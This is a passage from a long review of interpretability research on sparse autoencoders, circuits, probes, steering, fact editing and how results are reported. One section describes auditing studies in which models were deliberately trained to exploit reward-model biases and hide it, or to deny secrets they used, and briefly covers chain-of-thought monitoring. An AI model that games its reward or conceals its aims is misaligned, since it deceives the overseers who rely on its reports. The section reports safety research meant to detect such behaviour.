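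Song and colleagues therefore measured agreement directly. They trained several dictionary designs on Pythia-160M with a range of settings, and for each design reported the settings whose three runs agreed best. For TopK, matched features had an average similarity of 0.80. That average can't be compared with the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found, which is a share of features. A closer comparison is the share of matched pairs with a similarity above 0.58, which was about 83 percent. But the dictionaries were half the size of those Paulo and Belrose used for the same model, and smaller dictionaries tend to agree more.

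Common features agreed much better than rare ones, with an average similarity between partners of 0.96 for the most frequent features and 0.51 for the few that were active less than about twice in a million tokens. Features with similar directions usually had similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3 and those with the least similar averaged 1.7.

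Low agreement between two dictionaries doesn't prove that either is wrong. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on data made from only 80. Each dictionary contained close matches for the true features (0.95 on average), but two dictionaries matched each other less well (0.77) because each run filled the extra places differently. Researchers who study a real model have no list of true features to compare with, so they could calculate only the lower figure.

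Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the effect of the seed on a larger scale. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a similar one appears in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and unstable if one appears in at most 5 percent. They also compared architectures on the same layer. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces.

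| Architecture | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Dictionaries with the ReLU design agree with one another the most, but with about 60 active features they reconstruct the activations less accurately than TopK. They need 91 active features to come close to the accuracy that TopK achieves with 32.

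This ranking contradicts that of Song and colleagues, who found the highest agreement for TopK, but Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU dictionaries more consistent. The conflict may be partly because Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many features that were hardly ever active, which lowered their average agreement. The studies also selected settings differently. Overall, the evidence favours ReLU for agreement between runs, though not for accuracy.

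With more training, the share of unstable features in the main TopK setting fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

### What the dictionaries disagree about

Unstable features matter less to the reconstruction than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random features of each kind from a dictionary, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent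 of their descriptions and in 11 percent of the descriptions of stable features.

Dictionaries therefore agree best about what contributes most to the activations, though rare features may matter most to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable features are often different choices of axes for the same region of activation space, much as the rotated code described the same pictures with different coordinates. To test whether this could happen, they used artificial 32-dimensional data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. Separately trained dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learnt for the plane reappeared across dictionaries only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries did capture the shared low-dimensional structure.

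In GPT-2, the unstable features of one dictionary occupied roughly the same region as those of another. But by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, that region takes up roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, and two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary. It worked almost as well on dictionaries with other seeds, which it could not have done if the unstable features of each dictionary lay in unrelated places.

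If this explanation is right, the region may be a fact about the model, while its individual features depend partly on the seed. A monist could accept that and describe the region without choosing axes. That description would have fewer readable parts, since people generally find a single direction easier to name than a region of several hundred dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the explanation covers every unstable feature.

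They also made a dictionary more reproducible by pooling the features of several dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and training the result briefly. The resulting dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Selecting features that recur across many runs makes agreement more likely, but the selection still depends on the architecture and dictionary size the runs shared.

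### Features that split and combine

Larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and they also divide up shared information differently. To separate these effects, Leask and colleagues developed stitching, in which they insert a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap, and the sum now counts the same information twice. In that case, they replace the corresponding features in the smaller dictionary with those from the larger one.

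In a comparison of dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2 small, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was much higher than usual, while the larger dictionary's error rose only about half as much. The smaller dictionary had therefore left out information about the phrase, not just described it in coarser terms.

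In other cases, a broad feature splits into narrower ones. Earlier researchers found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three in a larger dictionary. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

A dictionary can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination and describe the same square by activating only "blue square". The second description is sparser, so training may produce it even though it adds no information and hides that colour and shape vary separately.

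To see whether real features are compounds like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each original direction. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model chose the right feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

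The "Einstein" feature is therefore not atomic in any obvious sense. Its parts don't fully describe it either, because the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The unexplained variance may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is evidence against purpose-independence, but weaker evidence against uniqueness, since dictionaries of 1,000 and 50,000 features describe activations at different levels of detail. Disagreement between dictionaries trained from different random seeds is a more serious problem for the monist, because those dictionaries have the same size, loss and data.

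### Features in random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its features are interpretable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this standard on networks that had learnt nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained dictionaries on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe a sample of features. They then gave the language model passages with some tokens marked, and it had to predict from the description whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

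For the larger models, the descriptions did about as well for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest. As a control, the team gave every token a new random code each time it appeared, so the network received no consistent information about the text, and the scores fell to about chance. A random network still transmits information about which token it received, so a feature that responds to the word "lion" can have an accurate description even if the network does nothing useful with that information.

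But most features in random networks responded to one token or a handful, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. So Heap and colleagues don't conclude that dictionaries of trained models are meaningless. An accurate description shows that a feature corresponds to something in the text, but other evidence is needed to show that the network learnt to compute it.

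Agreement between seeds may be part of that evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that very few features were stable across them, although the features' descriptions could again score well on interpretability. Reproducibility distinguished the trained model from the random one when interpretability scores did not, but it still doesn't show what a feature does. Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can accurately predict which new text activates a feature without confirming that the feature has any causal role.

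### Neurons and weights as units

Researchers can avoid disagreement between dictionaries by studying a network's own neurons instead of training a dictionary. They had largely given up on single neurons because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far too many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the circuits seemed so large partly because earlier comparisons used the output coordinates of multilayer perceptron blocks instead of the activations of their neurons. A block computes these activations first and then mixes them to produce its output. Its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a special status that the output coordinates lack.

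Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. Circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, in the technical senses of those terms, under mean ablation.

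As units, neurons have the advantages of being the same for everyone who downloads the model and leaving no reconstruction error. But a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret, since a neuron that helps with verbs may do something unrelated in other sentences. Agreeing on the units also doesn't determine a single circuit, since Yavuz found that separate subsets of 12 neurons could each change an answer. Circuit size doesn't favour neurons over learned features either, because both now give small circuits for the same task.

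A more radical proposal is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the weights. They want each component to be simple and each input to need as few components as possible. A component can include weights from several layers, so it can represent a whole piece of the calculation, whereas an ordinary dictionary describes only the activations at one place in the network.

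The components have to add up to the original weights, so the full set leaves nothing out. But different sets can add up to the same weights, just as 3 and 2 add up to 5 and so do 4 and 1. The choice among them rests on the preference for few, simple components, so uniqueness again depends on a measure of simplicity. Braun and colleagues demonstrated the method on toy models in which they already knew what the components should be.

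### How much a dictionary leaves out

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but with diminishing returns. In the GPT-2 small dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used, a 128-fold increase in size, from 768 to 98,304 features, reduced the average reconstruction error by 58 percent, from 2.72 to 1.14. The last doubling reduced the error by only 6 percent.

In the more recent comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, the dictionaries explained between 83 and 90 percent of the variance in one layer of GPT-2. The remaining 10 to 17 percent could be noise, or it could contain signals that the model uses in rare situations, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

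For a second measure, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model's predictions become, compared with setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the largest dictionary used by Leask and colleagues recovered 98 percent of the model's performance. The remaining 2 percent can still be a lot, because setting all the activations to zero is so destructive. Suppose the model's loss, measured in natural logarithms, is 3 normally and 13 with the activations at zero. Two percent of the difference is 0.2, so with the reconstruction the model typically gives the right next token about 18 percent less probability than with the real activations.

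Both measures also concern a single layer. A dictionary that reconstructed that layer perfectly would describe what the model represents there, but it would not explain how earlier layers produced that representation or how later layers use it.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to connect features across layers. The graphs use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts the output of a multilayer perceptron block from its input, so its features can stand in for the block's calculation. Each graph describes the model's response to one prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to others and to the output.

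For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas between the features for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". Arora and colleagues repeated this case study with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and altering those neurons could change the model's answer. Together, the two studies show that the intermediate step isn't specific to one kind of unit. Because they examined different models, it remains unclear whether both methods would find the same mechanism in one model.

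The transcoders don't predict the blocks' outputs exactly, so an attribution graph includes error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to predict. These make the totals correct for the prompt, but an error node has no interpretation, and the graph doesn't trace where the error came from. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given. It can trace information that a head moves from one token to another, but it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. If most of the interesting computation consists of choosing where to attend, the graph leaves it out.

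Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is the share of prompts on which the researchers felt they had learnt something, and the share of the model's computation that the graphs account for is presumably much lower.

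### Networks trained to be easier to explain

Researchers can train networks to have simpler units instead of looking for better units in ordinary networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in late 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so each neuron could have only a few connections. This method makes the model itself sparse, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged and makes the description of its activations sparse.

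The team then removed as many parts as possible while keeping good performance on simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For a few tasks, the team could follow the calculation from input to answer. In the quotation example, early neurons detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies that information to the place where the quotation should end.

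These explanations are fuller than those of most circuits in GPT-2, but they apply to the sparse models. An ordinary model that closes quotations equally well may do it differently. Gao and colleagues also trained "bridges" that translate activations between an ordinary model and a sparse one, so that researchers can make a change in the sparse model and look for a corresponding effect in the ordinary one. Bridges may help explain existing models, but a bridge is another learned translation and, like the alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, could itself create some of the apparent match between the two models.

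Sparse models also need much more compute to reach a given level of ability, and the ones in the study are tiny beside current commercial models. At that scale, sparsity might reduce the number of competing explanations as well as their size. Méloux and colleagues found that small networks had fewer explanations per task when they had less spare capacity, and cutting most of the connections removes one source of alternatives. But the pruning method returns only one circuit for each task, so there could still be other explanations besides the small circuits that Gao and colleagues found.

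## Whether an explanation made for one purpose serves another

Researchers mostly judge a circuit or a feature dictionary by how closely it reproduces the network's outputs or activations. But people want to use explanations for other purposes, such as predicting a mistake, changing an answer, correcting a fact or discovering a hidden aim. Since 2023 researchers have compared explanations on several pairs of these tasks, and the explanation that does best on one task often does poorly on the other, which suggests that no single explanation is best for every purpose.

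### What people ask for

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) sorts requests for explanation by whether they concern the model's mechanism or its social setting, and by whether they concern one case or a general pattern. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. An engineer who asks what inside the model led to this refusal wants what Yao calls a diagnostic explanation. An expectation explanation describes how the model tends to treat a type of applicant, such as people with irregular incomes. The applicant needs an explication, an account of the refusal that she can follow. A regulator may want a role explanation, which covers whether the bank should use such a model for this decision and who checks its answers.

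Yao holds that none of these four kinds of explanation replaces another, and compares a diagnosis to the flight recorder from a crashed aircraft. Investigators need the recording, but their report also covers the crew, the maintenance and the rules, and recommends changes. The four kinds still depend on one another, since an explication that doesn't match the model's mechanism would mislead the applicant. Zhong (2026) proposed in *GFGE* a common format for recording how any explanation method turns evidence into an account for an audience, but each explanation still depends on the question, the audience and the context.

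Much of this variety comes from differences in what needs explaining and who is listening, as in van Fraassen's theory. The regulator wants to know who checks the refusals, which is a fact about the bank that no account of the network could include. A harder test of purpose-independence is whether one account of a network's internals serves everyone who wants to predict or change what the network does.

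### Predicting what a model will do

A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, though the network may not use it.

Probes can also fail on new data. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that ordinary probes, which could use every activation, detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even when the kind of request was unfamiliar. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and co-authors compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the data. They similarly found that probes built on autoencoder features had no consistent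 advantage.

Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to a problem of identification, because the training data did not settle which features should carry over. For example, if every harmful request in the training data is also rude, a probe that detects rudeness scores perfectly on that data but misses harmful requests that are polite. In these tests, the representation that people find easier to read was less reliable for prediction.

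Successful monitoring may not require a known mechanism. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs that a cue in the prompt influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a case where this worked. The researchers then ran seven activation-patching tests, each more specific than the last, to look for a site in the model where they could selectively change the cue's effect. They compared cases in which the cue had changed the answer with matched controls, and overall they found no such site. The mechanism may be spread out, or the tests may be too limited to find it.

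### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on detecting concepts and on steering towards them. The tests used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the marks, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the question scores 0.

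| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small addition to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

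The probe is among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. The two rows for autoencoder features use features from the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for controlling it. Suppose a concept raises one neuron's activation by 1, and background noise adds the same random amount to that neuron and a second one. The best detector subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the noise. But steering along the detector's direction raises the first activation and lowers the second, even though the concept doesn't affect the second. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give a similar reason for steering with an autoencoder's decoder directions rather than its encoder directions.

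Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a further reason in the features themselves, some of which mainly track the input while others mainly affect the output. To measure a feature's effect on the output, they turned it up strongly while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and checked whether words associated with the feature became more probable. Features rarely scored highly on both the input and output measures. Input features were typical of early layers and output features of late ones. One early feature responded to the word "primary", and turning it up far enough made the model repeat "school". Turning up a late feature for hair to the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

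Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output and got AxBench steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in two layers of the larger Gemma model, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so something else in their procedure accounts for a good part of the gain, and most of it in the later layer.

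Other evidence suggests that the gap between detection and steering partly reflects poor matching of features to concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by comparing their activity with the tags users had put on online forum posts. These features proved "surprisingly causal" of their labels, even when selected by detection alone. With the full selection procedure, steering performed almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. The researchers kept only the 50 best matches from each selection and tuned the steering strength for each feature, so these are favourable cases.

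*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. Its experiments suggest adding related features whose directions are similar to a probe's. That would make sense if a dictionary had split one concept among several features, so that each captured only part of it.

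ReFT-r1 provides the most useful evidence on whether detection and steering conflict. It learns a single direction for each concept by training on both tasks at once. It detects concepts about as well as a probe and steers more than five times as well. One direction can therefore work for both tasks much better than the probe's scores suggest, though both tasks had to be specified in advance.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

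The best-known mismatch comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example, a model completing a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers are taken to carry.

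They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one multilayer perceptron block, to make the model give a false answer. They scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

(new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If editing works best where a fact is stored, edit success should be higher at layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

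These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 percent of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

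Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. A transformer accumulates information over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. Knowing where a fact is stored is therefore not enough to decide where to edit it, although a full explanation of how the model recalls the fact could help. The result is evidence that a fact's location is a small part of that explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise calls localisation a useful starting point but not an analysis by itself.

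Later work shows that the mismatch isn't universal. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and the success of edits rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits continued to succeed beyond the layers that tracing identified.

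Tracing can also locate the same fact at different layers depending on how the sentence is phrased. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris appears at layer 12, 16 or 20. This comes from a handful of examples rather than a systematic measurement, but an engineer who wanted to edit one layer would not know which to choose.

### What a successful edit proves

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where in the network a behavior is located. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B to tell true answers from false ones. They chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed direction to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that editing the chosen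 heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones.

They then trained the best edit they could find for a given set of heads. At the chosen heads, it worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but edits at random heads were often just as good. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The only advantage of the chosen heads was that edits there shifted the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers slightly further. A trained edit can evidently produce the behaviour from many places in the model, so its success at one place is poor evidence that the model normally produces the behaviour there.

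Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose one direction, a, is −1 for one name and 1 for another, but no later component uses it. Changing a second direction, d, would change the answer, but d is 0 for both names. Makelov and co-authors call this a dormant pathway. Suppose an experimenter copies only the coordinate along the diagonal between a and d, from a run with the second name to a run with the first. As with the parasite features of Sutter and colleagues, this changes both directions, and d becomes 1. The answer changes, and the experimenter may conclude that the model stores the name along this diagonal. In normal use, however, a has no effect on the answer and d carries no information about the name.

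They called this an "interpretability illusion" and reported cases in indirect object identification (IOI) and factual recall. For factual recall, they linked such directions to ROME-style edits. This link would help explain why edits succeed in layers that tracing doesn't identify.

Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of AxBench, replied in 2024 with Geiger and other developers of distributed alignment search, one of the criticized methods. They argued that sensible explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition would reject explanations that Makelov and co-authors accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions.

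Part of this dispute is about what an explanation is for. A direction that works through a dormant pathway may be a good way to control the model if it keeps working on new inputs, but it is a false explanation of what the model does when nobody intervenes. But Wu and his co-authors defended such directions as more than a means of control. Whether the definition misclassifies sensible explanations is a technical question with the same answer for everyone. People can also reasonably disagree about which pathways are dormant, because a pathway that never varies in one set of sentences may be active in another.

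### Audits of models with planted aims

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and other Anthropic researchers, describes an audit, in which investigators aren't told what to look for. The researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded by examining autoencoder features, searching the data and asking pointed questions. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data.

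Cywiński and co-authors trained models that used a secret, such as the user's gender, but denied knowing it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). In most of their settings, the best way to uncover the secret was to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and tests an AI investigator with different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested separately did not help the investigator reach the right conclusion. The investigator did best with tools that generate varied prompts and do not use the model's internals.

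An explanation can be good enough for auditing a model but not for editing it. A vaguely described feature helps an auditor if it leads them to search the right part of the training data, even if turning the feature up or down does nothing useful. Conversely, a precise account of one circuit doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know that the circuit matters. Because auditors use features as clues, a successful audit doesn't establish that the underlying explanation is correct. Researchers can measure an audit's success by planting an aim in the model for auditors to find, but aims that arise in ordinary training may leave different traces.

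### How much each task needs to identify

Joshi and colleagues propose that classification, steering and knowledge editing require different strengths of identification. The pictures whose left and right halves have brightness z₁ and z₂ illustrate this. Rotating the code (z₁, z₂) by 45 degrees gave w₁ for contrast and w₂ for overall brightness.

They suggest that knowing the true variables up to an affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch, mix and shift them in any reversible way, is enough for classification. Neither coordinate has to mean anything by itself. A classifier for "the left half is brighter than 2" works equally well in both codes, because z₁ > 2 is the same condition as w₁ + w₂ > 2√2.

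Steering may need blockwise identification, in which researchers can separate groups of related variables but not the variables within each group. If politeness and warmth form one block and the topic another, steering towards politeness may also add warmth, but it shouldn't change the topic. For knowledge editing, Joshi and colleagues require elementwise identification, in which researchers can isolate each variable but can't determine its scale or its position in the list. For example, an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should leave everything else unchanged.

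This would explain why a direction that is adequate for classification can be useless for control. But elementwise identification, the strongest of the three, would be enough for all the tasks, so the proposal doesn't support the view that each task has its own best explanation. The tasks differ in the minimum they require. Joshi and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point for research and leave open, among other questions, which minimums are sufficient.

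### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025 Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends giving up full reverse engineering as the main goal. It advises researchers to start from an ultimate goal, such as detecting deception in advanced models, and choose a proxy task that they can measure now and that would bring them closer to that goal. They should then try the simplest method first, even if it is only a prompt or a probe. Progress is judged by results on the proxy task, so a low reconstruction error or a convincing feature description doesn't count by itself.

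Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that mechanistic understanding can separate hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from outside, such as whether or not a model is scheming, and is more likely to remain useful when models change. He compared it to debugging a program with a proper debugger instead of printing out a few values. He also pointed to progress on smaller and more faithful circuits, including his team's work on sparse models.

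Joshi and colleagues argue, against the pragmatic programme, that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a probe might detect every lie in a set of role-playing exercises by recognising role-play, and then miss a lie told in earnest. Pragmatists can respond by testing on more varied tasks, as the DeepMind team did with unfamiliar harmful requests, but in doing so they accept that the alternatives must be ruled out. The objection still doesn't show that anyone needs a complete explanation, because it is enough to rule out the alternatives that would matter for the goal.

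The pragmatic programme does not require explanation to depend on purpose. Someone could believe that a single complete account would serve every purpose and still prefer probes because the account would take too long to produce.

### Dependence on purpose or incomplete explanations

Most of these failures are what we would expect from incomplete explanations. Tracing finds where information is but not how later layers would respond to a change. A probe finds a pattern that correlates with a concept but not what the pattern does. If an account included both the input features and the output features for a concept, someone who wanted to detect the concept would know to read one place, and someone who wanted to steer the model would know to write to another. They would consult different parts of one account, as the monist says the three people asking about "Mary" do.

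Scientists sometimes train a network on data about a natural phenomenon and then explain the network, hoping to learn how the phenomenon works. Even a complete explanation of the network seems insufficient for this purpose. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it do not together provide that knowledge. Suppose a network predicts heart disease from photographs of the eye, and a perfect explanation shows that it relies on the width of the blood vessels. Narrow vessels might contribute to the disease or might only accompany old age, and the network would predict equally well in either case. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes evidence from outside the network. This limits the uses of explaining a network, but it doesn't show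 that the network has several best explanations, because the scientist wants an explanation of heart disease, not of the network.

An explanation might fail at a new job because it was made for a different purpose or because it is incomplete. To tell which, researchers would need to compare accounts of the same behaviour that differ in coverage, and to do so on several jobs. The networks that combine shuffles of five cards would be a good place to start, since compact proofs already support the account of some of them. One team could use that account to predict the network's errors, to change a single answer without affecting the rest, and to find a change someone had planted in the weights. Each rival team would have a tool made for one of these jobs, and the same time and computing power as the first team.

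If the general account does worse only because it is incomplete, the lead of the specialized accounts should shrink on every job as the general account covers more of the network. If two accounts covered the network equally fully but each did better at a different job, that would be evidence that an account's usefulness depends on its purpose. The test needs limits on time and computing power because, without them, anyone could work out every answer from the list of weights, and all complete accounts would do equally well.

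## How interpretability results are reported, and what pluralism would change

To reuse an explanation for a new purpose, a reader needs to know what its authors tested, but often has to infer this from a phrase such as "these heads perform the task" or "the model encodes gender". Joshi and colleagues surveyed claims in 50 interpretability papers to find out how often the wording could suggest more than the experiments showed.

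### Three rungs of evidence

The survey uses a scale devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three rungs. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain activation pattern affects whether a language model refuses harmful requests. They could ask:

1. Association: does the pattern predict refusals?
2. Intervention: does changing the pattern change how often the model refuses?
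3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that the model answered, would changing the pattern have made it refuse?

Probes provide evidence of association, while ablation and patching provide evidence about interventions. Evidence of association doesn't settle a question about interventions, and neither kind of evidence settles a question about counterfactuals.

In medicine, the step from the second rung (intervention) to the third (counterfactuals) is large, because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. It is less clear how large the step is for a network, since researchers can run the same prompt with and without a change. Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual claim also depends on what one holds fixed, and they leave open when patching is enough to establish such a claim.

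### What the survey found

The 50 papers date from 2021 to 2026 and contain 186 claims. Each claim received two scores. The method rung is the highest rung that the experiment can reach. The claim rung depends on the wording: "correlates with" and "is decodable from" count as 1, "mediates" and "causally affects" as 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as 3. The gap between them is

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

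If the only evidence is a probe and the authors write that the model "encodes" a property, the gap is 2.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 percent). The wording was too strong by one rung for 76 claims and by two rungs for 23. In a typical case, researchers ran a patching experiment and then wrote that a head "performs" a task or that they had found "the circuit" for it. The average rate of gaps was highest in papers on circuit discovery (64 percent) and lowest in applied papers (35 percent). The rate was about 53 percent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

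Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could understand the wording, and that a gap does not mean a finding is wrong. One paper whose authors claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm had a gap, even though several groups had replicated its results.

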